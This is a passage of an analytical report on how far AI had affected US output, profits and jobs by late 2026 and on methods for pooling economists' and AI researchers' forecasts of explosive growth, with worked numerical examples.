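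The subtraction misses some indirect effects. Baker argues that rising share prices, which he links to AI, have encouraged people to spend more, but that data centres are also taking construction workers from other projects. Construction other than data centres has been falling since early 2025. Neither effect is evidence that AI is raising output by doing work.

### Adoption, profits and jobs

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60 percent. A firm counts as a user whether it uses AI to draft a few emails or to run a whole department, so these figures are a poor measure of how much work AI does.

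Few firms report large gains. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than before. We would expect this if most firms have bought AI but not yet reorganised around it, but also if AI saves them little.

The labour market shows a clearer change. A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US finds that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, mainly because firms have hired fewer people rather than laid workers off.

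The report names AI only as a possible cause. The decline began five months after ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have replaced anyone with it, and companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Even if AI caused the whole shortfall of 1.5 million jobs, its effect would amount to about 1 percent of US employment.

### Fast progress in AI over the same period

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this conjecture about prime numbers since 1859. Earlier that month, an AI system at the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-standing problem in quantum computing.

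AI agents have also improved quickly at paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often they complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. By November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent.

AI is also doing more of the research that improves AI. Anthropic estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, so the increase is more certain than the exact figure.

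These results count against Acemoglu's view that AI is unlikely to bring large advances in research within ten years. They are weaker evidence against his distinction between easy and hard tasks. A computer can check every step of a proof, but it can't check the diagnosis of a persistent cough in the same way, so a proof can be easy in Acemoglu's sense even if it is extremely hard for people to find.

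### Are the sceptics still winning on points?

In May 2026, AI Frontiers judged that people who expect small effects were "winning on points". Its reasons were that fewer than 10 percent of firms in most sectors used AI, hard tasks remained hard, health care was slow to change, pay gaps between occupations were not narrowing, and science was not becoming more productive.

By December, the adoption figure looked out of date. The comparison isn't exact, because overall adoption can reach a quarter of firms while many sectors remain far below that. The Census Bureau has also broadened its question about AI, which may explain some of the rise. According to AI Frontiers, faster adoption in regulated industries with many workers, such as health care, would be the more telling sign, but the overall figure doesn't show whether that has happened.

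The claim about hard tasks has also weakened, at least for work on a computer. In science, the proofs show that AI can solve problems that had defeated people for decades. But AI Frontiers proposed broader measures:

- patents per dollar of research spending
- the time from starting a project to filing a first patent
- the success rate of clinical trials

A mathematical proof affects none of these directly. Sceptics therefore still lead on output and profits, but their lead on capabilities has largely gone.

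### Why ordinary growth fits all three cases

In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) expect evidence of AI's effects to appear in the usual order for a technology of this kind. The technology first becomes better and cheaper, then firms invest in it and adopt it, and productivity and employment change noticeably only after that. In late 2026, the US is well into the investment stage.

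People who expect small effects can point to this delay and to the small share of work that AI does profitably. Jones can point to weak links, because theorem proving is such a small part of GDP that doing it for free would barely raise output.

Those who expect explosive growth mostly expect it when the economy is close to fully automated, and a rapid acceleration can look small in its early years. If AI added 0.1 percentage points to growth in 2026 and its contribution doubled every year, it would add only 0.4 points in 2028, less than the latest revision to quarterly growth. It would add an average of 0.6 points a year from 2026 to 2030, but more than 25 points in 2034. A forecaster looking only at GDP through 2028 could not distinguish this path from a small, steady gain.

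The data count against the fastest forecasts. In GATE's default run, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027, and nothing in the 2026 figures suggests such a jump is near. In Jones and Tonetti's fast run, growth per person starts above 4 percent, about twice the current US rate. Their slow run, which stays close to 2 percent for decades, fits the data easily.

### Observations that would separate the cases

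Some other measures should diverge sooner than GDP. The predictions below follow from the arguments for each case, but the revenue thresholds are rough judgements.

| Observation | AI adds little | Slow acceleration | Explosive growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research output per dollar | Keeps falling in most fields | Rises where AI can do most of the work | Rises every year, including in laboratory science |
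| Wages | Little change in the gap between exposed and unexposed work | Pay rises fastest in work that machines can't do | The same at first, then pay falls behind output everywhere |
| AI companies' revenue | Stays near 1% of GDP or below | Levels off at a few percent | Passes 10% and keeps rising |
| Physical work | Robots remain mostly in factories | Robots spread over decades | Robots build factories and more robots |

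Research output has to be compared with spending. US investment in research and development rose at an annual rate of 7.5 percent in the third quarter, according to *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026). If useful discoveries rose at a rate of 5 percent, each dollar would be producing fewer of them. New drugs and materials would be a better test than mathematics of whether AI can speed up research in general, because mathematics needs no laboratories or patients.

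Wages are hard to interpret because AI can raise or lower pay in the work it affects. In his slides, Jones contrasts radiologists, whose pay has risen as machines do some of their tasks, with Uber drivers, whose pay would fall if cars did the whole job. Falling pay for copywriters would show only that AI can do copywriting. If pay also fell for electricians and nurses while output rose quickly, that would be evidence that few weak links remained.

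AI companies' revenue may be the earliest evidence. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of about 0.3 percent of US GDP. If that share tripled every year, it would reach about 0.9 percent in mid-2027, 2.7 percent in mid-2028 and 8 percent in mid-2029. Anthropic has been growing faster than that. Fortune reports that its quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year, though growth slowed to 47 percent in the latest quarter. Revenue overstates the companies' contribution to GDP because they pay much of it to suppliers of chips and power. Still, computing's share of income never rose far above 4 percent, even after decades of progress, so an AI share well above that would be a break with the past.

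Physical work shows the least change. Manufacturing productivity fell 0.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026 and has grown by only 0.3 percent a year since late 2019. The AI boom still depends on human builders, and Baker cites widespread reports that businesses can't find enough construction workers. If robots began to relieve that shortage, they would be automating one of the tasks that now limit how fast AI can expand.

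## How to combine the two camps' forecasts

Data on robots, wages and AI revenue may take years to settle the dispute. Until then, anyone who needs a probability of explosive growth, such as a government planning its pensions, has to get it from forecasters who disagree. Combining their probabilities into one is called pooling. Elkin and Pettigrew point out in *Opinion Pooling* that no pooling method works for every purpose. Each method rests on a different assumption about why the forecasters disagree, and in this dispute the choice of method can change the combined probability by a factor of three.

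### Averaging with equal weights

The simplest method is to average the forecasts. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to the scientist Francis Galton, who found in 1906 that the average of 787 guesses at an ox's weight was remarkably accurate. Some people guessed too high and others too low, so their errors largely cancelled out.

*Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) reviewed more than 200 publications and found almost unanimous agreement that combining forecasts makes them more accurate. Simple averages often did as well as elaborate methods. *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set* (Stock and Watson, 2004) tested this on economic growth between 1959 and 1999, with up to 73 predictors for each country. Forecasts from single predictors were unreliable and on average did worse than a rule based only on past growth. Combined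 forecasts often beat that rule, and taking the mean was among the best ways to combine forecasts.

Combined forecasts often do well when every forecaster gets equal weight, even though this ignores who has been more accurate in the past. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports Smith and Wallis's explanation that estimating the weights adds errors. Suppose two forecasters make independent errors, with variances of 9 and 11. The best weights are 55 percent for the more accurate forecaster and 45 percent for the other. Using equal weights instead raises the variance of the combined error by only 1 percent. But weights estimated from a short track record might be 70 and 30 percent, which would raise it by 9 percent.

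Weighting forecasts equally works best when the forecasters are about equally good and know different things. Most of the evidence comes from quantities that people forecast repeatedly, such as next year's output. This evidence supports equal weights as a starting point for forecasts of explosive growth, but it can't show that the two camps are equally good at forecasting something that has never happened.

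### Averaging log odds

Two forecasts can be combined by averaging their probabilities or their log odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p), and the log odds are the logarithm of the odds. Averaging the log odds of two forecasts is equivalent to multiplying their odds together and taking the square root.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* describes someone who hears a probability of 10 percent from one expert and 1 percent from another, and doesn't know which to trust. The plain average is 5.5 percent, while averaging the log odds gives 3.2 percent. If one expert is exactly right and the other is wrong, 5.5 percent is correct, because the true figure is equally likely to be 10 percent or 1 percent. Averaging log odds makes more sense if each expert has seen part of the evidence and misjudged it somewhat.

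Averaging log odds also handles new evidence more consistently. Suppose both experts see evidence that is ten times as likely if the event is coming as if it isn't. Taking the plain average after they update gives 31 percent, while taking it before updating gives 37 percent. Averaging log odds gives 25 percent in either order.

The drawback of averaging log odds is that one very confident expert can dominate the result. If the more sceptical expert said 0.01 percent instead of 1 percent, the plain average would fall only from 5.5 to 5 percent, but the log-odds average would fall from 3.2 to 0.3 percent. Nobody has a track record that could justify the difference between 1 percent and 0.01 percent for explosive growth. Anyone who averages log odds should therefore first ask the most extreme forecasters whether they mean their figures literally.

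### Extremizing

If several people each think an event is 60 percent likely, but for different reasons, someone who knew all the reasons should be more than 60 percent sure. Extremizing adjusts for this by moving the pooled probability further from a starting point, usually 50 percent. The Good Judgment Project did this in the tournament it won. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* adds that probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so random errors in forecasts near either end tend to pull the average towards the middle.

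Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) argue in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* that the starting point should be the event's base rate, or how often it normally happens. In Phoenix, where it rains on about 10 percent of days, a 40 percent forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30 percent one, even though it is closer to 50. If two forecasters start from 10 percent and each moves to 20 percent because of separate evidence, their combined forecast should be 36 percent. If they relied on the same evidence, it should still be 20 percent. Lichtendahl and colleagues find that shared information weakens the case for extremizing (moving the combined forecast further from the base rate) and can even reverse it.

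Economists and AI researchers share a lot of information, since they read the same papers and use the same growth theory. They also disagree about the base rate, which depends on whether one looks at the past 150 years or the past ten thousand. Suppose the pooled probability of explosive growth is 10 percent and we extremize it by multiplying its distance from a starting point, in log odds, by 1.5. The result is about 4 percent if the starting point is 50 percent, but about 27 percent if it is a base rate of 1 percent. Because the result depends so much on a disputed base rate, it is safer not to extremize.

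### Cooke's weights

In *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies expert judgement, set out his method for weighting experts by their performance. The experts first answer test questions from their own field, to which only the organisers know the answers. For each question, an expert gives 5th, 50th and 95th percentile estimates.

Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about one true answer below their 5th percentile, nine between their 5th and 50th, nine between their 50th and 95th, and one above their 95th. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, match this pattern no better than the expert being scored. An expert whose counts are 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores about 0.62. An overconfident expert whose ranges are so narrow that the counts are 5, 5, 5 and 5 scores about 0.0001.

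Cooke multiplies this calibration score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, since an expert could otherwise do well by giving uselessly wide ones. But narrow ranges rarely make up for poor calibration, because calibration scores differ by large factors. Experts whose calibration falls below a set cutoff get no weight at all.

The method assumes that people who do well on the test questions will also do well on the real one. That is reasonable for ordinary growth, and Rennert and colleagues asked their panel of growth economists eleven questions with known answers. For explosive growth, the nearest available test would use industries that machines have already transformed. Experts could estimate, for example, what happened to prices, output and jobs in the ten years after a country automated its telephone exchanges. Good answers would be some evidence that they understand automation,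 though the rest of the economy still relied on human workers.

### Splitting the question in two

All these methods can be applied to a forecaster's final probability or to the steps behind it:

P(explosive growth) = P(capable AI) × P(explosive growth if capable AI) + P(no capable AI) × P(explosive growth without it)

Capable AI here means AI that can do nearly all work, including physical work. The last product is small and covers explosive growth that comes from less capable AI or has some other cause. The other two probabilities are answers to the AI question (will capable AI arrive?) and the growth question (if it did, would explosive growth follow?).

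The numbers below are illustrative, with the remainder set to zero. They exaggerate the typical disagreement, since Karger and colleagues found that economists and AI experts gave similar forecasts of AI progress up to 2030.

| | AI question | Growth question | Explosive growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 60% | 65% | 39% |
| Economists | 20% | 10% | 2% |

Four reasonable ways of combining these numbers give very different answers.

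| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average the final answers | (39% + 2%) / 2 | 20.5% |
| Average the log odds of the final answers | square root of 0.64 × 0.020, as odds | about 10% |
| Average each part, then multiply | 40% × 37.5% | 15% |
| AI researchers on AI, economists on growth | 60% × 10% | 6% |

Averaging the final answers gives a higher figure than averaging each part because it keeps each camp's two answers together. In effect, it assumes that one camp is right about both questions and that each camp is equally likely to be the one. If capable AI then arrived, that would be evidence for the AI researchers, who thought it three times as likely as the economists did. Their weight on the growth question would rise from 50 to 75 percent, and the pooled answer to that question would rise from 37.5 to 51 percent. Averaging each part separately assumes that being right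 about AI has nothing to do with being right about growth.

The 6 percent comes from using AI researchers' answer on AI and economists' answer on growth, because those seem to be their areas of expertise. This combines the higher answer on AI with the much lower one on growth. Swapping the two fields would give 13 percent. Using the economists' answer on growth also assumes that they are the experts on that question, although the answer depends partly on what the machines would cost and how well robots would work.

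The choice of method matters about as much as the choice of experts. This table shows the same three averages with different weights on the AI researchers' forecasts.

| Method | 25% weight | 50% weight | 75% weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the final answers | 11% | 20.5% | 30% |
| Average the log odds | 5% | 10% | 21% |
| Average each part, then multiply | 7% | 15% | 26% |

If both camps get equal weight, averaging the probabilities instead of the log odds doubles the combined forecast. Getting the same increase while still averaging log odds would require raising the AI researchers' weight from 50 to 75 percent.

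Most of the gap between the camps comes from the growth question, on which neither field has a track record. If the economists accepted 60 percent on the AI question but kept their answer on growth, their final probability would rise only to 6 percent, far below the AI researchers' 39 percent.

Allowing for explosive growth without capable AI raises the sceptics' forecast more. If both camps gave explosive growth a 1 percent chance without capable AI, the AI researchers' total would rise from 39 to 39.4 percent and the economists' from 2 to 2.8 percent. The log-odds average of the two totals would rise from 10 to 12 percent.

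Before pooling forecasts, it helps to check that the forecasters are answering the same question. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to compare what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI. They paired optimistic conclusions about jobs with pessimistic ones from different speakers, and only 37 percent of the pairs contradicted each other. In the rest, one person could have held both views. Growth forecasters may also be answering different questions. If an AI researcher's 60 percent refers to software and the 65 percent assumes cheap robots as well, multiplying them gives too high a probability.

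Splitting the question into two carefully defined parts is usually enough. Using many more can make the resulting forecast too low if the parts tend to hold or fail together, as with Moll and Imas's five conditions.

### Updating the weights on a track record

Goldman applied Bayes' rule, a method of multiplying odds, to agreeing experts. Applied to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the same rule gave odds of perhaps 4 to 1 that AI specialists understand AI progress better than superforecasters do. The tournament didn't compare AI researchers with economists, but if the same odds held between them, the AI researchers would get 80 percent of the weight on the AI question.

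The same record bears on the growth question only if understanding AI goes with understanding how economies respond to it. Suppose there is a weak connection, so that whichever camp understands AI better has a 60 percent chance of being the better one on growth too. Then the AI researchers' weight on the growth question becomes

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56

Their weight rises by 30 percentage points on the AI question but by only 6 on the growth question. If there were no connection, their weight on the growth question would stay at 50 percent.

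In the worked example, the new weights raise the pooled answers to 52 percent on AI and 41 percent on growth, which raises their product from 15 to 21 percent. Someone who gave the AI researchers 80 percent of the weight on both questions would get 28 percent. Hinton's mistake about radiologists is a reason to keep the connection weak, but it probably isn't zero, because someone who knows what future machines can do also knows something about which human tasks will remain.

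Economists have a good record on ordinary growth, but that record would be about equally likely whether or not they were right about growth after full automation. It should therefore hardly change how much weight we give their forecasts of growth after full automation.

### Errors that forecasters share

Averaging can't remove an error that everyone makes. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two of their errors is r, their average is as good as that of

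n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, twelve forecasters are worth 1.8 independent ones, and even a thousand would be worth slightly less than two.

Counting each of Cunningham's fourteen forecasts equally gives the twelve low ones 86 percent of the weight. If the forecasts' errors have a correlation of 0.5 within each group and zero between the groups, the low group should get about 58 percent. Many of these forecasts answer different questions, so nobody should simply average them, but the calculation shows how much equal counting can overweight the larger group.

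Nobody knows the true correlations, and Clemen reports that weights based on estimated ones have performed badly. A rougher correction is to average the forecasts that share a method first, and then average across methods, so that all the estimates that use Acemoglu's formula count as one. Clemen also cites a study in which most of the gain in accuracy came from the first two or three forecasters, so adding a forecaster with a different method probably helps more than adding a tenth with the same one.

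Forecasters in the same field may also agree because of who chose to enter it. Suppose that 20 percent of students expect explosive growth, and that these students are four times as likely as the others to go into AI research. Half of new AI researchers will then expect explosive growth before they have learned anything on the job. Economics may attract people who prefer measured effects to speculation, which would lower the average forecast among economists.

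The best correction would be to ask people what they believed before they entered the field and count how many have changed their minds. If the share of believers among AI researchers rose from 50 to 70 percent as they gained experience, only the rise would be evidence about AI. Surveys that follow the same people over time, as LEAP does, could start collecting this information from young researchers now.

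### Doubt about the models

A forecaster may get a very low or very high probability from a model that is itself wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg discussed this problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), using the fear that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth as their main example. If a physicist calculates that the chance of disaster is one in a billion, the chance that the calculation contains a mistake is far greater than that. They therefore separate the two cases:

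P(event) = P(event if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(event if it isn't) × P(not sound)

Suppose an economist's model gives explosive growth a 0.1 percent chance if capable AI arrives. The economist is 90 percent sure of the model, and would give explosive growth a 20 percent chance if the model turned out to be wrong. The overall probability is

0.001 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.021

or about 2 percent, which is 21 times the model's own figure. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that the model is wrong.

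Doubt also lowers high probabilities, though by a smaller factor. Suppose an AI researcher's model gives explosive growth a 95 percent chance, and the researcher is 80 percent sure of the model and would put the chance at 10 percent if it is wrong. The overall probability is then 78 percent. Both camps have good reason to make this adjustment. Acemoglu's calculation sets aside the feedback that could make growth explode, and GATE implies far more investment in AI than companies have made.

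A forecaster should adjust for possible mistakes only once, before pooling. A 10 percent forecast on the growth question needs this adjustment if someone read it straight off a model, but not if they had already allowed for mistakes when they gave it.

### When the tail matters more than the median

All the pooled answers in the worked example are below 50 percent, so if growth is either ordinary or explosive, the median forecast is ordinary growth, whether the chance of explosive growth is 2 percent or 39 percent. Taking the median of several people's probabilities can lose just as much information. If nine people put the chance at 1 percent and a tenth person puts it at 60 percent, the median is 1 percent and the mean is 6.9 percent.

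Karger and colleagues combined their respondents' growth forecasts in two ways. For their main results, they took the median forecast at each percentile, which put the economists' 90th percentile for growth in the late 2040s at 7 percent under rapid AI progress. They also averaged the economists' whole distributions, which preserves the disagreement between them, and this raised it to 8.4 percent. They warn that averaging distributions is not necessarily the most accurate method, but it is better for measuring how much probability a group gives to unusual outcomes.

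Whether a small chance of explosive growth matters depends on the decision. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion preparing for explosive growth, which would save $20 billion if it happened. Preparing is worthwhile if the probability is above 5 percent. All four methods in the worked example give a higher probability than that, so the government doesn't need to choose between them. If preparing would save only $8 billion, the threshold would be 12.5 percent. Averaging the final answers or each part would then favour preparing, while averaging log odds or dividing the questions between the fields would not.

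It therefore makes sense to work out the threshold before arguing about methods. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly recommends treating forecasts about AI in general as a guide to which scenarios need a plan, as defence planners do when they prepare for attacks they consider unlikely. It also recommends deciding in advance which events should prompt a review, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks. For explosive growth, a government could choose a more relevant trigger, such as robots building a large share of new data centres, and delay the most expensive preparations until that happens.
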